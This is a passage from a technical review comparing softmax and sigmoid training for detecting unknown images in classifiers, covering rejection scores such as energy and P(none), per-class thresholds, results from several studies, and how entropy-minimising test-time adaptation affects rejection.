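| NUS-WIDE (81 concepts) | 0.608 | 0.836 | 0.883 |

Wang and colleagues also tried using only the largest term of the sum as the score. Its AUROC matched that of the maximum logit to every reported digit, because log(1 + exp(z)) rises with z and so both scores rank images in the same order.

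These networks all use sigmoid training, so the MSP column comes from the bottom-left cell of the grid. MSP's poor results here don't carry over to images with one label each. When a photograph contains four known objects, softmax divides the probability among them, so MSP falls even if the network recognises the image well. The sum also does better largely because the images contain several objects. With one label per image, BCE pushes all but one logit well below zero, so usually only one term of the sum is large.

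Since 1 − s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(z_k)), the sum equals minus the log of (1 − s_1) × … × (1 − s_K). If the K answers are independent, that product is the probability that every answer is "no".

### The probability of "none"

When each image shows at most one known class, the calculation changes. Call the product above N. The probability that class k is the only "yes" is

N × s_k / (1 − s_k) = N × exp(z_k)

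Combinations with two or more "yes" answers are impossible, so the calculation drops them and divides by the total that remains, N × (1 + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). The factor N cancels:

P(none) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / (1 + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

These are the outputs of a softmax with an extra class whose logit is always 0. For the logits 8, 2 and 1, the three exponentials sum to 2,991, so P(none) is 0.0003. For the logits −2, −8 and −9, they sum to 0.136, so P(none) is 0.88.

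The sum of exponentials is exp(energy score), so P(none) falls as the energy score rises. Rejecting images with P(none) above a threshold is therefore the same as rejecting images with an energy score below a corresponding threshold. The formula for P(none) adds only an absolute probability, which is meaningless for a softmax-trained network because its logits have no fixed zero point.

Even after BCE training, P(none) is not the probability that an image is unknown. For the earlier blurred photographs of cats and dogs, whose ideal logits under BCE are 0.85 and −0.85, the formula gives

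P(none) = 1 / (1 + 2.33 + 0.43) = 0.27

although every one of these photographs shows a cat or a dog. The error comes from treating the answers as independent, when "not a cat" actually implies "a dog". With ideal outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, P(none) drops to 0.01. On images like those in the training set, P(none) thus measures doubt between known classes.

### Results with the combined probabilities

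*Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) derives the same K + 1 probabilities from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from separate sources. The system rejects an image as unknown if P(none) is at least as high as every class probability. It rejects the image as ambiguous if the highest class probability is below a threshold, and otherwise names that class.

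The test treats an image as unknown when P(none) is at least as high as every class probability. This happens exactly when no logit is above zero or, equivalently, when no sigmoid output is above 0.5. The test is therefore the same as the basic rule of *DOC*, the sigmoid network for documents. Computing AUROC requires varying the threshold, so Cheng and colleagues use a score based on both P(none) and the highest class probability.

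Their networks also replace the usual last layer with *prototypes*, learned centres μ_k in feature space:

z_k = −ξ(‖h − μ_k‖² − τ_k)

Here ξ is a scale factor and τ_k is a learned threshold. Every logit falls as the features move away from all the centres, as in the distance-based logits of Padhy and colleagues. An extra loss term pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. A hybrid version adds a CE loss on the K + 1 probabilities.

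The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet classes. The CIFAR results are averages over six sets of unknown images, and the ImageNet results use Textures as the unknown images.

| Last layer and loss | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CE | MSP | 0.916 | 0.766 | 0.834 |
| Ordinary, CE | maximum logit | 0.926 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
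| Ordinary, CE | energy | 0.922 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| Prototypes, CE | MSP | 0.919 | 0.786 | 0.838 |
| Prototypes, CE | distance to nearest centre | 0.936 | 0.790 | not reported |
| Prototypes, BCE | K + 1 probabilities | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.868 |
| Prototypes, hybrid | K + 1 probabilities | 0.947 | 0.815 | 0.859 |

The 0.027 lead of the BCE row over the top row on CIFAR-10 combines changes to the last layer, the score and the loss. Adding prototypes contributes 0.003, replacing MSP with the distance to the nearest centre (the equivalent of the maximum logit) contributes 0.017, and switching to BCE and its K + 1 score contributes 0.007. On CIFAR-100 the last step contributes more, 0.019 of a total of 0.043. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, this step adds only 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100.

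On the 500 ImageNet classes, the ordinary CE network with the energy score beats both sigmoid versions. Cheng and colleagues found a different order when they trained only a new last layer on a vision transformer already trained on all of ImageNet. Prototypes with BCE reached 0.912, compared with 0.876 for prototypes with CE and MSP, and 0.871 for an ordinary CE layer with the maximum logit. They didn't report a distance score for the CE prototypes, so it's unknown how much of the improvement comes from the loss.

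The K + 1 score separates known from unknown images only slightly better than the largest sigmoid output. On the same hybrid-trained WideResNets, its AUROC was 0.002 higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 higher on CIFAR-100.

Neither loss consistently gave higher accuracy on known classes. With the ResNet-18 prototype networks on CIFAR-100, BCE reached 78.0% and CE 77.0%. CE did better with WideResNet (80.7% against 80.3%) and on the 500 ImageNet classes (79.8% against 79.3%). The ordinary ResNet-18 reached only 75.8% on CIFAR-100, but it trained on batches of 128 images, while the prototype networks used 64. Cheng and colleagues found that doubling the batch size lowered a prototype network's accuracy by about one percentage point.

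They also measured how well each score separates correct from incorrect predictions on known images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.878 for MSP, 0.863 for the BCE network's K + 1 score and 0.825 for the energy score. Xia and Bouganis also found that the energy score is weaker at finding the classifier's own mistakes.

### A separate threshold for each class

All the scores so far use one threshold for every class. In the full version of *DOC*, Shu and colleagues set one for each class from the network's outputs on its training examples. These outputs lie below 1, so the method reflects each of them to the other side of 1, computes the standard deviation σ_k of the combined set, and uses the threshold

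t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_k)

If σ_k is 0.05, the class's sigmoid output must be at least 0.85. If σ_k is 0.17 or more, the threshold stays at 0.5. A network that fits its training examples very closely has a tiny σ_k, so its threshold is close to 1 and may reject many new examples of the class.

The fitted thresholds helped most when few topics were known. Compared with a threshold of 0.5 for every class, they raised macro-F1 by 6.4 points on newsgroup posts and 10.1 points on product reviews when 25% of the topics were known. With 75% known, macro-F1 fell by 1.2 points on the posts and rose by 0.4 points on the reviews. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) reports that fitted thresholds improve rejection significantly but may worsen classification of known classes.

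When *DOC* accepts an image, it names the class with the highest output, even if that output is below the class's threshold. Suppose the cat output is 0.90 with a threshold of 0.95, and the dog output is 0.80 with a threshold of 0.70. *DOC* accepts the image because the dog output is above its threshold, but labels it a cat because the cat output is higher.

### The collective decision score

Jang and Kim argue that the outputs of the other classes also contain evidence, since a cat is more likely when the dog and truck outputs are low. They give each class a small network of its own on top of shared features, train these with sigmoid outputs, and compute

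score for class k = z_k − (average of the other K − 1 logits)

The system uses logits instead of sigmoid outputs because most of the sigmoid outputs for wrong classes are practically zero. It names the class with the highest score if that score exceeds the class's threshold, and otherwise rejects the image. Each class's threshold is set so that 95% of its training images are accepted and correctly labelled.

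Adding a constant to every logit leaves this score unchanged. For example, it is 6.5 both for the logits 8, 2 and 1 and for −2, −8 and −9. The method therefore discards the common level of the logits, as the softmax does, and the same score can be computed from softmax outputs. If all images have the same common level, the score ranks them exactly as the maximum logit does.

Jang and Kim report only macro-F1, averaged over the known classes and the "unknown" class, so their results don't separate accuracy on known classes from rejection of unknown images. Each test used equal numbers of known and unknown images. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. The CIFAR-10 column averages results over four sets of unknown photographs.

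| Method | MNIST, unknown: Omniglot | MNIST, unknown: noise | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.592 | 0.826 | 0.645 |
| *DOC* | 0.863 | 0.921 | 0.756 |
| Collective decision | 0.918 | 0.953 | 0.836 |

The collective decision has the highest macro-F1 in all three columns, but it differs from the softmax in its network, loss, score and way of choosing thresholds. In a separate experiment that varied some of these parts, a plain sigmoid layer did better than the separate class networks when the score and thresholds were unchanged. Adding the collective decision raised the macro-F1 of the class networks by as much as 0.336, in a test with all 100 CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns.

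That gain includes the effect of replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds fitted on the training images. The experiment also didn't test the collective decision score on a softmax-trained network, so it can't show that the method needs sigmoid training.

### Entropy on sigmoid outputs

Entropy is a common measure of doubt for softmax outputs:

entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

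The entropy of the softmax outputs is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. Because the outputs must add up to 1, low entropy always means that one class dominates.

When all sigmoid outputs are near zero, every term s_k log s_k is also near zero. An image with low outputs for every class can therefore have the same low entropy as an image with a high output for only one class. The table compares a well-recognised cat, using the logits that minimised BCE in the earlier example, with Image 2, which fits no class. The last column sums the entropies of the individual yes-or-no answers, which also include the terms (1 − s_k) log(1 − s_k).

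| Image | Logits | Largest sigmoid output | Entropy formula applied to s_k | Sum of yes-or-no entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised cat | 2.83, −3.17, −4.17 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Image 2 | −2, −8, −9 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The largest sigmoid output clearly separates the two images. The ordinary entropy formula gives them almost the same value, and the sum of yes-or-no entropies makes Image 2 look more certain than the cat. In one sense it is, because all three of its outputs are fairly firm "no" answers. But rejection depends on whether any answer is "yes", and entropy measures only how firm the answers are. In classifiers that adapt during use, switching between entropy and maximum probability can reverse the outcome of a comparison.

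Dividing the sigmoid outputs by their sum before computing the entropy doesn't solve the problem. When all the logits are very negative, s_k is almost equal to exp(z_k), so the division gives nearly the softmax outputs. For Image 2, the largest output becomes 0.996, and the entropy is again close to zero.

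## Tests of both outputs on fixed classifiers

A fixed classifier finishes training before testing begins. None of the studies below compares CE with BCE in isolation, most often because the score changes as well as the loss.

### Ten classes and a hundred

Padhy and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each loss and chose the learning rate and other settings by random search. They scored each image by its largest softmax or sigmoid output.

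| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.703 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.642 | 0.670 |

On both datasets, the sigmoid networks were about as accurate on known classes as the softmax networks. The same was true of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, though Padhy and colleagues give no AUROC for that test.

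The large gains on CIFAR-10 are measured against a weak softmax baseline. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained an ordinary softmax ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC averaged 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.733 for the softmax network in the table and 0.845 for the sigmoid network. On SVHN, the softmax network of Liu and colleagues reached 0.919 with maximum softmax probability (MSP), compared with 0.893 for the sigmoid network here.

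The order of the two softmax results is also unusual. A CIFAR-10 network normally rejects similar images better than a CIFAR-100 network does, and Genç and colleagues found averages of 0.882 and 0.809 respectively. In the table, the CIFAR-10 network does worse, at 0.733 against 0.800. Something in the CIFAR-10 training probably harmed the softmax network's confidence, and sigmoids avoided most of that harm.

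The gain from sigmoids on CIFAR-10 could have vanished on CIFAR-100 because there were a hundred classes instead of ten, or because the networks were trained differently. Padhy and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with the Adam optimiser and list no weight decay for them, while they trained the CIFAR-100 networks using gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. They also describe the CIFAR-10 network as a ResNet-20 in one place and as the much larger Wide ResNet 28-10 in another.

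The gain of 0.002 on CIFAR-100 is too small to count as evidence. When Genç and colleagues repeated their softmax training five times, the AUROC on similar images had a standard deviation of 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for CIFAR-100.

### Distance-based logits

Padhy and colleagues also tested the distance-based logits described earlier, in which w_k is a learned centre for class k:

z_k = −‖h − w_k‖

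These logits are never positive, so an ordinary sigmoid output could not exceed 0.5. Padhy and colleagues therefore double it:

s_k = 2 / (1 + exp(‖h − w_k‖))

The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would give values above 1. The output is 1 when the features lie at the centre, 0.54 at a distance of 1 and 0.09 at a distance of 3.

With a softmax, the learned centres can be far from the features of their classes, because an image gets the right label as long as its own class's centre is the nearest. In a two-dimensional example, Padhy and colleagues found that softmax training left the centres away from the features, while sigmoid training placed them close to the middle of each class.

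This looks like an advantage for rejection, but the distance-based sigmoids had the lowest AUROC of the four designs in every test.

| Last layer and output | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.642 |
| Ordinary, sigmoids | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.802 | 0.670 |
| Distance, softmax | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.786 | 0.674 |
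| Distance, sigmoids | 0.681 | 0.619 | 0.767 | 0.597 |

Padhy and colleagues argue that AUROC undervalues distance-based sigmoids. They prefer to plot accuracy against confidence on a mixture of known and unknown images. For each confidence threshold, the curve shows the share of images above it that are labelled correctly. An unknown image above the threshold always counts as an error. The distance-based sigmoids trained on CIFAR-100 did well on this measure.

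AUROC measures how well a model's scores separate all known images from unknown ones. The curve measures how well they separate correctly labelled known images from everything else, so a model does better on it by giving its own mistakes low confidence. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 known and 100 unknown images, and each labels 80 of the known ones correctly. Both give those 80 images high scores and the unknown images low scores. The first model also gives its 20 mistakes low scores, in the same range as the unknown images, while the second gives its mistakes high scores.

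| | AUROC | Accuracy among accepted images | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes score low | 0.90 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Mistakes score high | 1.00 | 80% | 0.80 |

The second model has the higher AUROC, although the first makes no errors on the images it accepts. Both have the same OSCR because OSCR does not count mislabelled known images.

In general, let a be the accuracy on known classes. Let R be the chance that a correctly labelled known image outscores an unknown one, and W the same chance for a mislabelled known image. Then

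AUROC = a·R + (1 − a)·W

and the first term, a·R, is the OSCR. Low confidence on mistakes reduces W, but W has little weight when the network is accurate.

This formula shows that the explanation can't account for the whole shortfall. Suppose the distance-based CIFAR-10 network labelled 90% of known images correctly. Even if all its mistakes scored below every house number, its AUROC of 0.619 would put R at only 0.69. Correctly labelled photographs would then score below house numbers in nearly a third of pairs, so the design was poor at rejection by either standard.

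The accuracy curve also has a weakness, because it compares models at the same threshold rather than at the same number of accepted images. For example, squaring every confidence value would turn 0.9 into 0.81 without changing how the images rank. Fewer images would then pass any given threshold, and these would usually be the more reliable ones. A model can therefore look better on this curve just by being less confident on every image.

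Distance-based logits also scaled badly to ImageNet, where the sigmoid network that used them was less accurate than the softmax network. Padhy and colleagues suspect that a batch of 4,096 images contains too few examples of each of the 1,000 classes to place the class centres well.

### Apple leaves, flowers and cars

The largest reported gain from sigmoids comes from a classifier with five classes. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The network started from ImageNet weights and was trained on 8,527 photographs. The unknown images showed flowers, surface textures and cars.

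Shah's results cover three combinations of loss and score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

| Loss and score | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, textures | AUROC, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE, MSP | 0.934 | 0.415 | 0.775 | 0.482 |
| CE, energy score | 0.934 | 0.404 | 0.777 | 0.516 |
| BCE, largest sigmoid output | 0.942 | 0.794 | 0.844 | 0.751 |

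An AUROC below 0.5 means that the softmax network was usually more confident about a flower than about an apple leaf. Sigmoid training corrected this without lowering accuracy.

Changing only the score barely helped. On the softmax network, replacing MSP with the energy score changed the AUROC by −0.011 on flowers, 0.002 on textures and 0.034 on cars. The maximum logit would probably have done no better, since with five classes it is always within log 5 (about 1.6) of the energy score. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training loss.

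However, Shah also computed the distance from each test image's features to those of the five most similar training images. On the softmax network, this distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than the sigmoid network's outputs. So a score based on the softmax network's features could distinguish flowers from leaves without any retraining.

Shah's softmax baseline is also surprisingly weak. MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.990 on unrelated images in the ImageNet-pretrained networks of Pearce and colleagues, which were trained in much the same way. Shah gives two values for MSP on flowers, 0.415 in the main results and 0.58 in the comparison with feature distances. Using the second value reduces the gain from sigmoids from 0.38 to 0.21.

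Shah tried a small number of settings for each method, kept the best, and reported no repeat runs. A gain of 0.2 or more is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 0.008 difference in balanced accuracy could easily be.

Even the sigmoid network was unreliable. Its FPR95 on cars was 90%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of leaves also accepted 90% of cars. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of cars would also reject most leaves.

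### Hundreds of classes

Roady and colleagues tested both losses with many more classes, training ResNet-18 networks on either 500 ImageNet classes or 217 scene classes from the Places collection. The hardest unknown images came from the remaining classes of the same collection. An easier set came from the other collection, and the easiest was random noise. The AUROC and OSCR figures are averages over five runs.

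| Measure | ImageNet, softmax | ImageNet, sigmoids | Places, softmax | Places, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 75.4% | 65.0% | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| AUROC, same collection | 0.785 | 0.698 | 0.589 | 0.639 |
| AUROC, other collection | 0.823 | 0.737 | 0.604 | 0.636 |
| AUROC, noise | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.758 | 0.999 |
| OSCR, same collection | 0.652 | 0.521 | 0.368 | 0.358 |

The accuracies in the first row follow from the paper's two versions of OSCR, one of which is divided by accuracy. (Roady and colleagues also quote 78.0% for the 500-class network, without naming the loss.)

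On ImageNet, sigmoids did worse than softmax on everything except noise. Their accuracy was about 10 points lower, and their AUROC was about 0.09 lower on both sets of photographs. The extra classification errors explain only part of the drop in AUROC, because R also fell, from 0.86 with softmax to 0.80 with sigmoids. R is OSCR divided by accuracy, which gives the chance that a correctly labelled image scores higher than an unknown one.

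On the hardest set for Places, AUROC was 0.05 higher with sigmoids than with softmax, while OSCR was slightly lower. AUROC equals a·R + (1 − a)·W, where a is the accuracy on known images, R is the chance that a correctly labelled known image scores above an unknown one, and W is the same chance for a mislabelled known image. R hardly changed (0.70 for softmax and 0.71 for sigmoids), but W rose from about 0.47 to 0.57. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from accepting known scenes that the network mislabelled, which does not help a system that has to name them.

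Roady and colleagues also applied the same scores to both networks, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the score better than the other studies do. The table gives AUROC on the hardest unknown images. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence. The other two scores use only the features. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the known images, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the features.

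| Score | ImageNet, CE | ImageNet, BCE | Places, CE | Places, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output | 0.785 | 0.698 | 0.589 | 0.639 |
| ODIN | 0.852 | 0.740 | 0.474 | 0.633 |
| One-class SVM | 0.696 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.672 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.714 | 0.685 |

On ImageNet, CE did better than BCE with every score, although only by 0.001 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, BCE did better with three of the four scores, but the best result came from a CE network with the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of score can therefore change which loss does better, even with the same networks.

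On the hardest ImageNet test, using a separate threshold for each class, as in *DOC*, lowered the sigmoid network's AUROC from 0.698 to 0.648 and made almost no difference to the softmax network's.

The sigmoid networks may have done badly because Roady and colleagues gave negative examples less weight to offset their greater number, so that positives and negatives counted about equally in the loss. With 500 classes, an exact balance would require multiplying each negative term by 1/499. If a photograph of a cat then got a sigmoid output of 0.5 for dog, the error would add only 0.0014 to the loss instead of 0.69, and training would do little to teach the network the difference between similar classes.

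Kornblith and colleagues did not change the loss and started the offsets at a negative value. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their sigmoids were 0.9 points more accurate than a softmax. The 10-point drop in accuracy is therefore probably not typical of sigmoids, and the accompanying poor rejection may not be either. But they did not test rejection, so their results don't show how a well-trained sigmoid network would handle unknown images at this scale.

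### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

The small accuracy gains from BCE would also improve rejection if higher accuracy on known classes improved rejection by itself. Vaze and colleagues made the best-known case for such a link in *Open-Set Recognition*, which also recommended the maximum logit. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising unknown ones. Roady and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made their networks deeper or wider.

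Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, object that such studies compare networks of different designs and sizes, so a larger network might improve both accuracy and rejection without one causing the other. They therefore kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet) fixed and varied only how they trained the networks. They tested 56 networks with 21 rejection scores on eight sets of unknown images.

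Rejection improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08, compared with 0.38 below it). The table lists some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all scores and unknown sets.

| Training | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (images altered to fool the network) | 63.9% | 0.803 |
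| Standard | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| AugMix (blends of distorted copies of an image) | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| *ResNet strikes back*, recipe A1 | 80.1% | 0.847 |
| *ResNet strikes back*, recipe A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| *ResNet strikes back*, recipe A3 | 77.5% | 0.791 |
| TorchVision, second version | 80.9% | 0.743 |

Part of the rise in AUROC at low accuracy comes from mislabelling fewer known images. Krumpl and colleagues report that with MSP, correctly labelled known images scored higher than unknown ones 91% of the time on average, compared with only 68% for mislabelled known images. If both rates stayed the same, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would add 0.037 to AUROC. Going from 76% to 80% would add only 0.009, and a recipe that changes the features can easily cancel that.

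Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to strong regularisation, such as Mixup and CutMix. In networks trained this way, the features are more compressed and the maximum logits vary less, so known and unknown images overlap more.

Recipes A1, A2 and A3, which train with BCE, all made the network more accurate than standard training did but worsened average rejection. This doesn't show that BCE harms rejection, because the recipes also use Mixup and CutMix, another optimiser and different training lengths. CutMix lowered the average AUROC by 0.09 when it was the only change to standard training, about as much as A3 did. The largest fall in average AUROC came from the TorchVision recipe, which keeps the softmax. The average AUROC also differs by up to 0.08 among A1, A2 and A3, although all three use the same loss.

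The choice of scores may also put the BCE networks at a disadvantage. Krumpl and colleagues found that several leading scores performed best, or nearly best, on the standard network, which researchers had probably used to develop them. MSP also applies a softmax to the logits, and a network trained with BCE was trained without one.

The match between a network and a score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the network (10%) or the score (7%) alone. Judging BCE would therefore require training with the A2 recipe, changing only the loss, and testing both versions with several scores.

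### Cross-entropy against other losses

Genç and colleagues compared CE with three other losses on ResNet-18 networks, with five runs each. They did not test BCE, but average precision (AP) loss, one of the three, also treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem.

For each class, AP loss ranks all images by their score for that class and penalises rankings that put images of other classes above images of that class. The precision at an image of the class is its rank among the images of that class divided by its rank among all images. If a class has three images, at positions 1, 2 and 4 in the ranking, their precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75. The average is 0.917, so the loss is 1 − 0.917 = 0.083.

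CE and BCE score each image from its own logits, whereas AP loss compares images with one another. Like BCE, AP loss depends on the overall level of an image's logits. Raising all the logits of one dog photograph by the same amount leaves its CE unchanged but moves it up the ranking for "cat", which AP loss penalises.

| Known classes | Loss | ID accuracy | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
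| CIFAR-10 | CE | 94.95% | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93% | 0.888 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | CE | 77.10% | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21% | 0.793 | 0.777 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | CE | 86.66% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | AP | 86.71% | 0.825 | 0.905 |

AP loss rejected unknown images slightly better than CE with ten classes and slightly worse with 100 and 200, at almost the same accuracy. Padhy and colleagues found a similar pattern for sigmoids, but the differences here are much smaller and the baseline is sounder. However, Genç and colleagues scored the AP networks by the entropy of a softmax, which does not change when all of an image's logits rise or fall by the same amount. If AP training had made the overall level of the logits useful for detecting unknown images, this score would not have reflected it.

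The other two losses use distances between features. Prototype loss, which pulls images towards a centre for their class, was the most accurate on CIFAR-100 (78.18%) but had a lower AUROC than CE there and on the 200 ImageNet classes. Triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart, matched CE in some rejection tests, but its accuracy was only 69% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on the ImageNet classes. Genç and colleagues conclude that CE is the most reliable default of the four, though they note that they paired each loss with its own kind of score.

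CE can lose to another softmax loss when training images are scarce. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, divide the softmax output for the true class by the sum of that class's outputs over every image in the batch. The loss for image x_i is then

−log( p_y(x_i) / (sum of p_y(x_j) over every image x_j in the batch) )

Zhan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the data, this loss has the same ideal outputs as CE. They report higher accuracy and better rejection than with CE when training on only a few thousand images. So two losses with the same ideal outputs can lead to different rejection even when both use the softmax. A gain from BCE therefore doesn't necessarily come from computing each class's sigmoid output independently of the other classes.

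### Accuracy and rejection side by side

Mucsányi and colleagues compared softmax and sigmoid versions of several uncertainty methods and reported out-of-distribution detection, but their out-of-distribution images are corrupted pictures of known classes. A classifier with a high score on their test would reject many images that it should classify. Their results therefore can't show whether sigmoids help reject images of unknown classes.

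The table below lists the comparisons that use unknown classes, except Jang and Kim's, which combines accuracy and rejection in one measure. Each change is the sigmoid (BCE) result minus the softmax (CE) result.

| Study | Known classes | Change in ID accuracy | Change in AUROC | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xiao and colleagues | 4 to 6 | OSCR rose by 0.005 to 0.028 | +0.006 to +0.024 | small images only |
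| Shah | 5 | +0.8 points (balanced) | +0.07 to +0.38 | weak baseline, no repeat runs |
| Padhy and colleagues | 10 | about the same | +0.11 and +0.19 | weak baseline |
| Padhy and colleagues | 100 | about the same | +0.002 and +0.028 | score changes with the loss |
| Cheng and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 100 | +1.0 points | +0.019 | score changes with the loss |
| Cheng and colleagues, WideResNet | 100 | −0.4 points | +0.001 | score changes with the loss |
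| Roady and colleagues, Places | 217 | −2.1 points | +0.03 and +0.05 | OSCR fell slightly |
| Roady and colleagues, ImageNet | 500 | −10.4 points | −0.09 on both photo sets | reweighted loss |
| Krumpl and colleagues, recipes A1 to A3 | 1,000 | +1.6 to +4.2 points | −0.02 to −0.10 | many other changes to training |

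## Tests on classifiers that adapt during use

A fixed classifier loses accuracy when fog, darkness or a dirty lens makes known objects look unlike the training images. *Test-time adaptation* is meant to recover that accuracy by updating the network on the unlabelled images it receives during use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method that most later work builds on, which makes the network more confident by lowering the entropy of its softmax outputs.

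Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x inside the network to

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, which normally come from the training images, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. For each batch of images, Tent takes three steps:

1. It computes μ and σ afresh from the batch.
2. It classifies the images.
3. It changes γ and β by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

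Wang and colleagues minimize entropy because networks usually label low-entropy images more accurately. For a single image, the method could reduce entropy to zero just by giving all the probability to the leading class. They rely on the batch to prevent this, because all its images share the same γ and β.

In the original tests, every image belonged to a known class. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the new μ and σ alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy steps cut it further to 14.3%.

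However, low entropy does not guarantee correct labels. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a later entropy method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The network adapted to one image at a time in this test, which makes the updates especially unstable.

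### Why unknown images do harm

For softmax outputs with entropy H, the gradient is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

A step that lowers the entropy therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability is above exp(−H) and lowers the others. The leading class's logit rises unless all classes are tied. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes only the leading class as rising, but a close runner-up can also rise at first.

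The formula does not depend on whether the image shows a known class. The teapot from the earlier example, with logits 0.7, 0 and 0, gets a push of +0.175 on its cat logit and −0.087 on each of the others, so each step raises the probability the network assigns to cat.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, traced how this happens inside the network. The class vectors stay fixed during adaptation, so the network gains confidence mainly by lengthening its feature vectors. In their test on CIFAR-10-C and SVHN-C, the feature vectors of both known and unknown images grew longer. Pearce and colleagues had found that softmax confidence can detect unknown images partly because their feature vectors are short, so adaptation weakens this signal.

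In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured the damage on batches in which half the images were corrupted house numbers. They scored the images by energy and let the network keep adapting through all 15 corruptions.

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | CIFAR-10-C: AUROC | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | CIFAR-100-C: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
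| None | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 |
| New μ and σ only | 84.2% | 0.804 | 57.2% | 0.725 |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 |

Gao and colleagues blame both parts of Tent, because unknown images also distort μ and σ. But in these tests the new μ and σ still improved accuracy and rejection, and the entropy steps then undid some or all of the improvement.

### Entropy with sigmoid outputs

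With sigmoid outputs, each class has its own yes-or-no entropy:

h_k = −s_k log s_k − (1 − s_k) log(1 − s_k)

Its derivative with respect to s_k is log((1 − s_k)/s_k), which equals −z_k. The derivative of s_k with respect to z_k is s_k(1 − s_k), so

∂h_k/∂z_k = −z_k s_k (1 − s_k)

Lowering this entropy pushes positive logits up and negative logits down. If all of an image's logits are negative, they all fall, and the image moves further towards rejection. The table gives the push on each logit for three earlier examples.

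| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Push from softmax entropy | Push from yes-or-no entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised cat | 2.83, −3.17, −4.17 | +0.021, −0.015, −0.006 | +0.149, −0.123, −0.062 |
| Image 2 (fits no class) | −2, −8, −9 | +0.021, −0.015, −0.006 | −0.210, −0.003, −0.001 |
| Teapot | 0.7, 0, 0 | +0.175, −0.087, −0.087 | +0.155, 0, 0 |

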